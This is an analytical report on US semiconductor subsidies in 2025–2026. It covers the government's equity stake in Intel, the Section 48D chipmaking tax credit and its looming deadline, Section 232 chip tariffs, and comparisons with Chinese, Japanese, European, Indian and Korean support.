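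- Commerce would pay the remaining $5.695 billion of the award and receive 274.6 million new shares, at $20.74 each.
- Commerce would also pay $3.175 billion under Secure Enclave and receive 158.7 million shares, at $20 each. These stay in escrow, held by a third party, until Intel receives the payments.
- Commerce received warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, and they expire after five years.

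The government agreed to release $8.87 billion to Intel in return for warrants and 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. Excluding the warrants, it paid an average of $20.47 a share. The warrants discourage Intel from selling its fabs. At a share price of $59.70, they would let the government buy $14.4 billion of stock for $4.8 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

Under the escrow terms, if Intel for any reason never receives some of the Secure Enclave money, Commerce still gets half of the matching shares for free and Intel cancels the other half. On share value alone, the government would do better to withhold the money whenever Intel's shares trade below $40, as they did when the two sides signed the deal. But it would then lose the secure chips that the programme was meant to provide.

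When the deal closed on 27 August, the two sides also rewrote the original award. They removed the milestones, the workforce rules and Intel's duty to share cash flow above a threshold, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for that date. Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and limits on its expansion in certain foreign countries remain.

The stake's value has swung widely since then. The prices in the table come from the Intel and GAO documents, Phillips's *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (2026), and International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026).

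| Date | Price per share | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (price in the agreement) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026 (record close) | about $141 | $61 billion |
| 15 July 2026 | $102.99 | $44.6 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | about $55 | $24 billion |
| 4 December 2026 (midday) | $59.70 | $25.9 billion |

At the December price, the stake is worth $17 billion more than the government agreed to pay for it. But the stake includes the escrowed shares, which Commerce receives only as Intel performs the Secure Enclave work and gets paid for it. Commerce paid $5.7 billion for the shares it received at closing, which are worth $16.4 billion. Commerce could not have sold at the June peak, because the agreement barred any sale for a year and allows only large public offerings after that.

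Because of the same rise in price, Intel (2026) recorded a $13.6 billion loss on the escrowed shares in the first half of 2026. It owed them to Commerce at $20 each, and they had become worth several times as much.

### Subsidy, purchase or changed contract

Intel and Trump have described the government's acquisition of Intel shares in incompatible ways. Intel (2025) announced that the government "agrees to purchase" the shares. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), Trump wrote that the United States had paid nothing for them and put their value at about $11 billion. Both descriptions are incomplete, because the government paid $5.7 billion at closing but had already promised Intel that money, provided that it met its milestones.

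The changed contract appears to have turned a subsidy into a share purchase, leaving very little of the original subsidy. Including the $2.2 billion that Intel had received earlier, the government's payments and promises came to $11.04 billion, almost exactly what Trump said the shares were worth.

The exchange looked poor for Intel's existing shareholders. The company gave up about $11 billion in shares for $8.9 billion in cash, much of which it might have received anyway. But it got the money sooner and no longer risked losing it by missing a milestone. It also gained a powerful shareholder with a reason to help it.

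After the change, the money no longer depended on building new fabs. The rewritten award counted Intel's projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done. GAO reports that Commerce no longer asks for progress on the old milestones. The $5.7 billion may have kept Intel financially healthy enough to build later, but Intel did not have to build anything more in return.

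### Arguments over the Intel stake

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the deal as a fair return for taxpayers, saying "We should get an equity stake for our money" (NTD, *US Seeks Intel Stake in Exchange for Federal Grants*, 2025). The idea also has support on the left. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had proposed requiring CHIPS Act grant recipients to give the government warrants, shares or debt, but their amendment failed (The American Prospect, 2025). Sanders supported the Intel stake, while Warren objected in a letter that Trump had given Intel billions "with no meaningful strings attached" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

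The paper gain of $17 billion equals more than half of all the direct funding Commerce had awarded by April 2026. However, it comes from one company during an AI boom, and a government that buys into many chipmakers should expect some to fail. The gain also doesn't show that the spending achieved its purpose of adding fabs in the country.

ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) argues that taking shares defeats the purpose of the grants, which was to close the cost gap between American fabs and foreign ones. The objection is strong because a grant compensates a company for benefits it cannot charge customers for, such as insurance against a blockade. If the company has to give up shares worth as much as the grant, the grant no longer offsets the higher cost of building in the United States. The objection is weaker if investors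 were refusing to finance a sound company, because the company then needs the cash even in exchange for shares of equal value.

The deal's legal basis is also in doubt. The law allows Commerce to provide direct funding, loans and loan guarantees, but does not list share purchases. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who led the bill with the Democrat Chuck Schumer, told reporters, "The intent was not for this to happen under the law." He declined to say he was concerned, according to The Denver Gazette's *Todd Young says Trump’s federal Intel stake violates the CHIPS Act* (2025).

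Young's account is good evidence of what the drafters wanted, but a court will look first at the text. Congress can decline to require shares without forbidding them, so the failed amendment doesn't settle whether they are allowed. Commerce had previously taken a claim on profits through upside sharing, but shares also carry votes and last after the project ends. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal unauthorised or void.

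Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the board and the Commerce Department in March 2026 and called the US government's 10% stake in the company illegal and "extortionary", according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Court papers include Intel's notes of a call with David Shapiro, a Commerce lawyer. Stan reports that Shapiro told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and told the company that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved a deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

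Another objection is that Commerce regulates the industry in which it now owns shares. It runs export controls through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), investigates chip imports before the president sets tariffs, and awards grants to Intel's rivals TSMC, Samsung and Micron. These decisions can raise or lower the value of its holding, which creates a conflict of interest even if no official acts on it. Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, has also warned investors that foreign governments might apply their subsidy laws to it because of the shareholding.

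The agreement limits the government's formal power, since Commerce must usually vote as Intel's board recommends, but the government's informal influence seems greater. Before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Tan called Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had told Semafor that he could accept warrants but that actual ownership moved the country towards nationalising businesses.

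The government could also press other companies to become Intel's customers. Shapiro advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. A new foundry needs orders most of all, and a grant cannot supply them. But if officials push an American chip designer towards Intel when TSMC would have made a better chip, the designer and its buyers end up with a worse product. Tesla is reportedly discussing AI chip production with Intel, though neither company has confirmed the talks and International Business Times reports no government involvement.

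### From fabs to packaging, memory and optics

Commerce has continued to ask for shares. In one newer award, USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government $277 million in equity for a $277 million "grant", and warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. The $277 million payment is a share purchase rather than a grant in the ordinary sense, even if the award documents call it direct funding. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, counts about 30 government deals with companies across several industries and calls their legal basis shaky. CFR welcomes the Intel lawsuit because Congress has not pushed back.

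On 29 July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million, and it will take a minority stake in each, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The three largest sums would go to:

- GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, which would get up to $300 million to put optical connections beside AI processors
- Kepler, which would get up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory
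- Multibeam, which would get up to $140 million for packaging technology that stacks and connects chips

Four smaller companies would share the remaining $189 million for materials, low-energy processors and detection of counterfeit parts. Because letters of intent are not final awards, Commerce can still change or drop the deals after further checks.

Commerce signed four more letters in October, for up to $389 million, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). Two-thirds of that would go to the fusion energy companies Helion ($175 million) and Commonwealth Fusion Systems ($85 million) to develop chips and electronics for their reactors. Vertical Semiconductor would get $73 million for chips that deliver power more efficiently in data centres, and Sibelco $56 million for purifying quartz. The article mentions no shareholdings, but Commerce's call for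 research proposals lets the department require them.

One technical reason to move beyond fabs is that AI processors sit idle while they wait for data, so faster memory and better connections can add as much useful computing as faster transistors. Optical links carry data as light, which uses less energy than copper. Packaging and memory have also limited the supply of AI chips more than logic has. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes the change for these reasons and argues that the United States should build strength at a few bottlenecks and rely on allies for the rest. Cytera also praises the awards for avoiding permanent state ownership, but Commerce will own a stake in each of the seven companies in the July round and has announced no date for selling.

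A simpler explanation is that Commerce had more room in its research budget. By July 2026 it had already awarded 89% of the main factory fund, but it had freed up money in the Act's separate $11 billion for research by cancelling $7.8 billion of earlier awards, mostly for a national chip research centre. It is now using that research money for packaging, memory and optics.

The previous administration also supported packaging, finalising $1.4 billion in awards, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces $1.4 Billion in Final Awards*. GAO followed three of those awards, worth $100 million each. Commerce terminated one and had not decided by July 2026 whether to continue the other two. One recipient had stopped work after Commerce withheld payment for completed milestones. The new research may help later generations of chips, but it will do little for the present memory shortage.

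### What other governments get for their money

China has used shareholdings as a main form of chip support since 2014. The finance ministry, state banks and state companies put capital into the Big Fund, which buys minority stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers and can sell them later. Provinces and cities run similar funds and often invest alongside it. SMIC, for example, raised money for its most advanced Shanghai fab by selling stakes in the fab to the Big Fund and the city's chip fund.

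The Chinese state therefore gets a share of any profit, as well as influence over what companies build. It also bears large losses. In Wuhan, a district government backed Hongxin, a foundry that ran out of money in 2020, and local officials took over the unfinished fab. City governments accept such risks partly because they want jobs, tax revenue and a local industry, which a private investor would not count as a return.

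Duchâtel and Sel (2026), in *A New Economic Security Consensus?*, cite estimates that China spent between €87 billion and €140 billion on chips from 2014 to 2024. Even the higher figure is only about a third of the roughly $500 billion implied by Goldberg and colleagues' count, most of which comes from an uncertain estimate of provincial spending. Duchâtel and Sel also cite reports of a further round of up to €60 billion. They put total American support, including tax credits, at close to €100 billion, so the two programmes may be closer in size than the Big Fund's reputation suggests.

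Japan has taken on most of the risk of a single new company, Rapidus. Founded in 2022, Rapidus aims to make 2-nanometre chips, although Japan had no recent experience making chips nearly that advanced. Its eight founding shareholders, including Toyota and Sony, initially invested 7.3 billion yen. The government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen by fiscal 2025, more than 200 times as much. Much of the early money paid for research that a public agency commissioned, so the state owned the equipment and could later exchange it for shares. In 2025 parliament also allowed the government to invest directly, starting with 100 billion yen. The government planned to take a "golden share", which would let it veto major decisions such as a sale to a foreign company. As a shareholder, the government would benefit if Rapidus succeeds, but it would lose much more than private investors if the company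 fails.

European governments usually do not take shares. EU law prohibits most state aid unless the European Commission approves it, and for chip plants the Commission has asked whether the plant is "first-of-a-kind", meaning Europe has nothing equivalent. A plant can pass this test without being advanced by world standards. In August 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion in German aid for a TSMC-led plant in Dresden that will make chips at 28 to 12 nanometres, which TSMC has made in Taiwan for years.

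The aid may cover only the gap that would otherwise make the project unprofitable. In return, the Dresden company agreed to fill priority orders during a shortage and to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany. Like American upside sharing, this lets the state benefit from the project's success without owning part of the company. Companies may still cancel a plant after aid has been approved or promised. Germany had offered Intel nearly €10 billion for two fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them in 2025 before receiving the money.

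India usually pays a larger share of a project's cost than the United States or the EU, and asks for less in return. Under a programme that began in 2021 with 760 billion rupees (about $10 billion), the central government covers half of an approved project's cost, paying as the company spends its own money, and states add more. For Micron's $2.75 billion packaging plant in Gujarat, the central government agreed to pay 50% and the state 20%, which left Micron with at most $825 million to pay. India gets a plant, jobs and tax revenue but no shares, so Micron will keep any profits, even though taxpayers would lose more than twice as much as Micron if the plant closed early.

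## Tax credits for building chip factories

The American tax credit for chip factories, in Section 48D of the tax code, now lets a company subtract 35% of the cost of qualifying property from its tax bill. Congress sets the percentage and lists the property that qualifies. Indian officials approve each chip plant they support, and American officials negotiate the size of each grant, but any company that buys qualifying property can claim the credit. No official judges whether the project needs the money, and there is no limit on the total amount companies can claim. The Trump administration exchanged Intel's unpaid grant for shares, but it cannot demand shares in return for the credit, because a company that meets the conditions has a legal right to it.

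A tax credit is worth more than a deduction of the same size. A $100 credit saves a company $100, while a $100 deduction lowers its taxable profit by $100, which saves it $21 at the US corporate rate of 21%.

A production credit rewards output instead of construction. The United States has one for batteries, solar components and critical minerals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Section 45X Advanced Manufacturing Production Credit* (2026) gives the rate for most critical minerals as 10% of production costs. A plant earns nothing from a production credit if it never opens, and little if it runs half empty. With an investment credit, the government pays part of the cost of the machines even if they later stand idle. Chipmakers also get the money sooner with an investment credit, which matters because most of a fab's cost comes before its first sale.

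### What qualifies, and how companies get the money

The Section 48D credit covers factories whose main purpose is to make chips or chipmaking equipment. Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that it applies to physical property integral to the factory's operation. Treasury regulations from 2024 include packaging plants and plants that produce wafers, but exclude office space. Chip design centres do not qualify, and neither do factories that purify gases for fabs, even though no fab could run without purified gases.

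A company claims the credit for the year in which it puts the property into service. The credit is 35% of the property's basis, roughly what the company paid for it, according to the statute as reproduced in Athena Tax's *§48D — Advanced manufacturing investment credit*. In 2025 Congress raised the rate from 25% for property that enters service after 31 December 2025, but left the deadline for starting construction at the end of 2026.

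Raising the credit from 25% to 35% without extending the deadline for starting construction mostly helped projects that companies had already chosen to build. A company that started a $10 billion fab in 2023, expecting a $2.5 billion credit, gets $3.5 billion if the fab opens in 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* criticized an earlier Senate draft, with a 30% rate, for the same reason. A House bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 3204* (2025), would have raised the rate to 35% and moved the deadline to 2030, but only the higher rate became law. It may still have persuaded some companies to start building in the eighteen months that remained.

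Most American business credits can only reduce the tax a company owes. A company claiming the chip factory credit can choose to treat it as tax already paid, and the Treasury refunds any amount above its tax bill. Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, so an ordinary credit might have been useless to it for years. A company that claims too much must return the excess and, unless it had reasonable cause, pay a 20% penalty, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*.

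The government can also take back a credit that it paid correctly. Under a rule called recapture, a company that sells the property or stops using it for chipmaking within five years must repay all or part of the credit. The share starts at 100% in the first year and falls by 20 percentage points a year, so a company that sold its $10 billion fab in the third year would repay 60% of its $3.5 billion credit, or $2.1 billion. A separate ten-year rule applies to companies that expand chipmaking in China and certain other countries. Neither rule requires repayment when a fab stays open but has too few orders.

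### What the credit is worth on a $10 billion fab

A fab with $10 billion of qualifying costs earns a $3.5 billion credit, but the company spends its own money first. Suppose it spends the $10 billion, on average, two years before the fab opens and receives the refund a year after it opens. At a discount rate of 8%, the credit is worth $3.5 billion ÷ 1.08³, or $2.78 billion, at the time of spending. At 5%, it would be worth $3.02 billion. At the 8% rate, one more year of delay would reduce the credit's value by another $0.2 billion. Companies can claim part of the credit on progress payments during construction, which shortens the wait.

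The company loses some deductions too. It can normally deduct the full cost of a fab from its taxable profit, either at once or over several years. If it takes the credit, it must first subtract the credit from the property's basis, so it deducts $6.5 billion instead of $10 billion. At a 21% tax rate, the missing $3.5 billion of deductions would have saved it $735 million. If the company could have deducted everything in the fab's first year, as the 2025 tax law often allows, the present value of the credit is

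credit rate × cost × (1 − tax rate) / (1 + discount rate)^years of delay

| Value of the credit | Amount | Share of the fab's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | $3.50 billion | 35% |
| After a three-year wait | $2.78 billion | 28% |
| After the wait and lost deductions, if the company deducts costs at once | $2.19 billion | 22% |
| After the wait and lost deductions, if it deducts them over five years | $2.28 billion | 23% |

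The company loses deductions only for costs that the government has covered, but the wait reduces the subsidy's value. So 28% is the better figure to compare with Miao's model of foundry competition, in which subsidies arrive immediately. It is close to the 25% recommended under that model if there is a 35% chance of trade stopping.

### A cost with no ceiling

When Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, the official estimate of the credit's cost was about $24 billion over ten years. That estimate was based on a 25% rate and far less construction than companies have since announced. TSMC's latest commitment to Arizona, of $100 billion, would alone earn up to $35 billion in credits if the company started building all the plants in time and all the spending qualified.

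Industry forecasts also point to a much higher cost. SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply and run fabs, expects American investment in fabs and advanced packaging to rise from $24 billion in 2025 to as much as $81 billion a year by 2030, according to Read's *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill to Urge Congress*. A credit on all $81 billion would cost about $28 billion a year. That figure may be too high, because some of the spending would not qualify and SEMI, which is lobbying for an extension of the credit, has reason to forecast high investment. But even half that cost, $14 billion a year, would exceed the original ten-year estimate in less than two years.

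The credit may well cost more than the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for grants and loans, which has received much more public attention. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) calls the credit the more important part of the law and "comparatively unsung". Company tax returns are confidential, so the public also learns less about who receives the credit than about who receives grants.

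### The deadline on 31 December 2026

To qualify, a company must begin construction by 31 December 2026, but the fab can open later. Under Treasury's regulations, a company can begin construction by starting significant physical work, such as digging foundations, or by spending at least 5% of the property's total cost, which would be $500 million for a $10 billion fab. Surveying the site, clearing land and obtaining permits are not enough.

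The company must then keep building. Treasury considers this requirement met if the property enters service within ten calendar years after the year construction began. A fab started this month could therefore earn the credit as late as 2036. Several buildings on one site can also count as a single project, so work on the first may preserve the credit for the rest. If the deadline for starting construction passes without an extension, the government will still pay for years, and the main effect will be on projects not yet started.

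Several bills in Congress would extend the credit. On 19 November Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced S.5809, which would extend the deadline by five years, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026) on the South Korean news site iNews24. Samsung has its main American plants in Texas, and TSMC has its main American plants in Arizona. An earlier House bill, the *SEMI Investment Act* (U.S. Congress), would extend the credit and also cover materials used in chipmaking.

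S.5809 went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose two leaders want an extension, according to the committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*. They introduced the 2021 bill on which Congress based the credit. Congress had not passed an extension by 5 December, and little time remains. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and Senate leaders are trying to combine a temporary spending bill with the annual defence bill and other priorities. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, mention a farm bill as a likely addition but not the chip credit.

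If S.5809 does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Congress could still renew the credit retroactively, as it has with other expired tax breaks, but a company choosing a site in early 2027 could not safely budget for the credit.

### Whether Congress should extend it

The industry's main argument is that companies need years to find a site, obtain permits and arrange finance, so a credit that might disappear has little influence on early-stage projects. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief executive until 2024, argued in a November article that a long guarantee would attract more new investment than a high rate for a short time. He wants the credit to run until 2032. The 2025 change supports his reasoning, since it raised the credit for fabs already under construction but offered nothing for any started in 2027.

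Gelsinger also cites flat screens, as 박 recounts. He says China made almost none in 2004 but, after heavy state funding, had 72% of the world market for liquid-crystal displays by 2024. Samsung and LG left that market for a newer kind of display, and Chinese companies are now advancing there too. Gelsinger warns that China is repeating the strategy in chips, and notes that the third round of its Big Fund, at about $47.5 billion, is larger than the CHIPS Act's $39 billion. That comparison leaves out the tax credit he is defending. China may also recover some of its money by selling shares, whereas the United States does not get the credit back if a fab succeeds. Flat screens show how quickly subsidised competitors can take over a market, but not whether a 35% credit would have prevented it.

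The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the credit to end. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Michel (2026) calls expiry the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres and the AI build-out. In an earlier article, *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, Michel (2026) argued that generally available rules, such as sales tax exemptions for business purchases, are not subsidies because they make the tax system more neutral. Section 48D fails that test because it covers 35% of the cost of a new factory for a chipmaker but not for a carmaker.

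It is less clear whether the credit subsidises data centres, because their owners cannot claim it and benefit only if it makes chips cheaper or more plentiful. While AI chips and memory are scarce, buyers' demand largely sets the price, and chipmakers keep most of the benefit. If the credit leads to more capacity, data centres should later get some of the benefit through lower prices. But the credit also supports factories that make chips for cars and weapons. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted the credit to cover AI data centres, server makers and parts for the electricity grid, which would subsidise data centres much more directly.

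The AI boom supports a different objection to the credit. If customers will pay very high prices for chips, companies have good reason to build fabs without public money. Supporters can answer that the aim is to have the fabs in the United States, as insurance against a halt in trade. That justifies covering the extra cost of an American site, but not giving a 35% credit to every company, including those with record profits that would have built there anyway. Officials who award grants can at least try to give each company only what it needs, but Congress chose a simple rule for the credit that treats all companies alike.

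The same reasoning applies to proposals to broaden the credit. SEMI wants it to cover materials, speciality chemicals, gases and design. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026), backed by 17 other business groups, also calls for it to cover design and research. The security argument supports including materials, because a fab cannot run without them, but it is weaker for design because American companies already lead the world in that field. The better argument for subsidising design is that know-how spills over, which is also true of research in many industries.

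### South Korea's and Japan's credits

South Korea offers tax credits of 20% to large companies and 30% to small ones for qualifying investment in chips, and credits of 30–50% for research, according to the SEMI statement that Read published. A $10 billion fab would therefore earn Samsung or SK Hynix a $2 billion credit at home, compared with $3.5 billion in the United States.

The difference is larger in a bad year because South Korea does not pay the credit in cash. A company can only use the credit to reduce its tax bill, and a minimum tax limits how much it can use in any one year. It can carry any unused credit forward for ten years. If losses forced SK Hynix to wait five years to use a $2 billion credit, the credit would be worth $1.36 billion at a discount rate of 8%. Memory makers' profits swing widely, and SK Hynix lost money as recently as 2023. However, South Korea's research credits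 cover work that the American chip credit does not.

Leddy reports that SEMI also says Japan reduces corporate income tax by 20%. That figure matches the cap on a production credit that Japan created in 2024 for older types of chip, such as the microcontrollers and power chips used in cars. A company earns a fixed amount for each wafer it makes and sells, for up to ten years, but can use the credit to cancel no more than 20% of its corporate tax in a year. The cap depends on the company's tax bill, so it is not comparable to a credit for 20% of a fab's cost. A company that owes $500 million in tax can save at most $100 million that year, however much its fab cost.

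Japan pays this credit only after a company has sold its chips, so the company bears the risk of an idle plant. But Japan also gives grants towards building plants for older types of chip, including up to 476 billion yen for TSMC's first Japanese plant, in Kumamoto. For the most advanced chips, it relies on grants and share purchases, as with Rapidus.

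## Tariffs and government purchasing rules

Grants and tax credits make a fab cheaper to build, while tariffs, purchasing rules and advance purchase commitments are meant to create demand for its chips. A tariff, or tax on imports, makes foreign chips more expensive for every buyer in the country. A purchasing rule limits what public agencies, or companies that take public money, may buy. In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if someone makes it to an agreed standard.

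Suppose an imported chip costs $100 and an equally good domestic one costs $120. A 25% tariff raises the import's price to $125, so buyers switch to the domestic chip and pay at least $20 more per chip. The domestic maker can then raise its price to just under $125. Under a purchasing rule, only the state or the companies it funds pay the extra $20, and everyone else can still buy the import for $100. Under an advance commitment, taxpayers pay the agreed price once the chip works. Until then, the developer and its investors bear the cost.

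A tariff protects a fab only in its home market. It doesn't help an Arizona plant sell to a Japanese carmaker, whereas a grant or tax credit lowers the plant's costs wherever its chips are sold. According to 박, former Intel chief executive Gelsinger argues that tariffs and tax credits can't replace each other, because tariffs give companies a reason to build in America and tax credits make the investment affordable. A high enough tariff could in principle make American fabs profitable without a credit, but chip buyers would then bear the whole cost.

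### What the American tariff covers

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports after the Commerce Department investigates their effect on national security (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*). In December 2025, Commerce reported that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. The department recommended imposing a narrow tariff immediately and a broad one, at a "significant" rate, after trade talks.

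President Trump took the first step on 14 January 2026. The order, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25% duty on certain computers and computer parts that contain a logic chip within one of two performance bands:

- processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
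- processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Processing performance here is roughly the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as covered chips. Few other chips qualify, based on the manufacturers' specifications.

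| Chip | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | No, its memory is too slow |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No, it is faster than both bands |

The duty therefore does not cover Nvidia's newer processors, any memory chips, or the ordinary chips in cars and phones. It does not even cover an H200 that has not yet been mounted on a board, because customs normally classifies loose chips under a heading that the order does not list.

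Covered products are also exempt from the duty if the importer will use them in the United States for any of seven purposes: data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry or the public sector. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes the duty as applying to products not intended for use in the country. Most of those products are re-exported, and the order denies importers the usual refund for re-exports. This lets the government collect its 25% charge on H200 sales to China.

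However, some American users may have to pay the duty too. Under the order, a site counts as a data centre only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established cloud company that puts H200s into a 40-megawatt building would therefore owe the duty unless it qualified for another exemption, while a rival whose site exceeded the threshold would not.

### A chip inside a finished server

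Many AI processors enter the country already inside servers. The order imposes a 25% duty on the full value of any listed product that contains a covered chip. The importer of a $300,000 server therefore owes $75,000, even if the eight H200s inside account for only $240,000 of the price. If the company imported only the boards that carry the processors and built the rest of the server in Texas, it would owe $60,000. The duty would not apply to a server bound for a 200-megawatt data centre, or to one with B200s, whatever its destination.

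A tariff on chips alone would have the opposite effect on assembly. The Texas plant would pay $60,000 on its imported processors, while a competitor in Mexico could put the same processors into a server and ship it across the border without paying anything. To avoid driving assembly abroad, a chip tariff must also cover finished products. That is hard to administer because a single AI rack holds thousands of chips and customs officers cannot see who made them.

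### How the tariff could hurt American AI companies

So far the duty has cost AI companies very little. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid no meaningful duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, and attributes this to the data-centre exemption. The performance bands must also be part of the reason, since Nvidia's newest processors fall outside them and need no exemption.

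The exemption may not last. The order required the commerce secretary to report on data-centre chips by 1 July so that President Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. By late August the Commerce Department had published nothing, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Data centres take years to plan, so their owners have to guess what duty will apply when the servers arrive.

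If a broader duty covered these servers, American AI companies would probably pay most of it. They cannot switch to domestic suppliers in the short run because the United States has too little capacity to make advanced logic and memory chips. Foreign chipmakers need not cut prices to offset the duty while buyers in other countries will take everything they make. Nvidia's profit margins are wide enough to absorb some of the duty, but it has little reason to do so while it has more orders than chips. If chips made up half the cost of a $10 billion site, a 25% duty on all of them would add $1.25 billion. A developer could avoid the duty by building in Canada or the Gulf.

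Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large data-centre owners, that ending the exemption would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The $90 billion figure looks high, since a 25% duty on all the processing units that Hsiao counted would come to about $72 billion a year, and the Treasury would receive that money. The estimate seems to depend heavily on the $450 billion of planned computing capacity that companies would supposedly cancel, delay or move abroad.

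A broad tariff could hurt American fabs as well. The second step could extend to chipmaking equipment, and nobody in the United States makes an alternative to ASML's most advanced machines. If a $10 billion fab needed $3 billion of foreign equipment, a 25% duty would cost it $750 million, more than a fifth of its tax credit. China, by contrast, waives import duties on critical equipment and materials that its own companies cannot yet make, according to Duchâtel and Sel.

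### The broader tariff and the terms for Taiwan

By early December 2026 the administration had not imposed the broader tariff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described its principle in September as "if you build here, you don't pay", according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Officials were also considering duties on laptops, games consoles and servers, and separate rates and quotas for each country. 蕃新聞's *川普再祭300％關稅威脅！不赴美設廠就課重稅 韓國半導體業首當其衝* (2026) reports that on 4 December Trump threatened foreign companies with tariffs of 100%, 200% or even 300%, depending on the industry, and said the tariffs would end once a company's American plant was producing. The threat may influence where companies build, even though it did not change any duty.

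Taiwan has the most detailed promise of relief. In a memorandum that USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* dates to 15 January, its companies undertook to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and its government to guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit. In return, U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* sets out two allowances against future Section 232 duties on chips:

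- While a Taiwanese company builds an American plant, it may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the duty, and pays a reduced rate on anything above that.
- Once the plant is complete, the company may import 1.5 times its new capacity without paying the duty.

Suppose a company builds a fab for 20,000 wafers a month. It can import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The new fab supplies the missing 20,000, so the company can sell as much in America as before, with 40% of it now made there. But the larger allowance during construction gives a company some reason to build slowly, so the length of the "approved construction period" matters. Another difficulty is that TSMC would earn the allowance, while customers such as Nvidia own the chips and often import them inside other products. If TSMC could decide whose chips used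 the allowance, it would gain even more power over its customers.

These terms offer relief from a tariff that does not exist yet. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026) reports that in May Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, asked Washington to confirm the allowances before imposing any new duty, and said that her government would help each company negotiate its quota. The American notice that put part of the deal into effect that day covered car parts, timber and aircraft components, but not chips (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

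The United States has made looser promises to other exporters. In August 2025 it agreed to cap any Section 232 duty on European chips at 15%. That November it told South Korea to expect terms no worse than those for any exporter with at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan.

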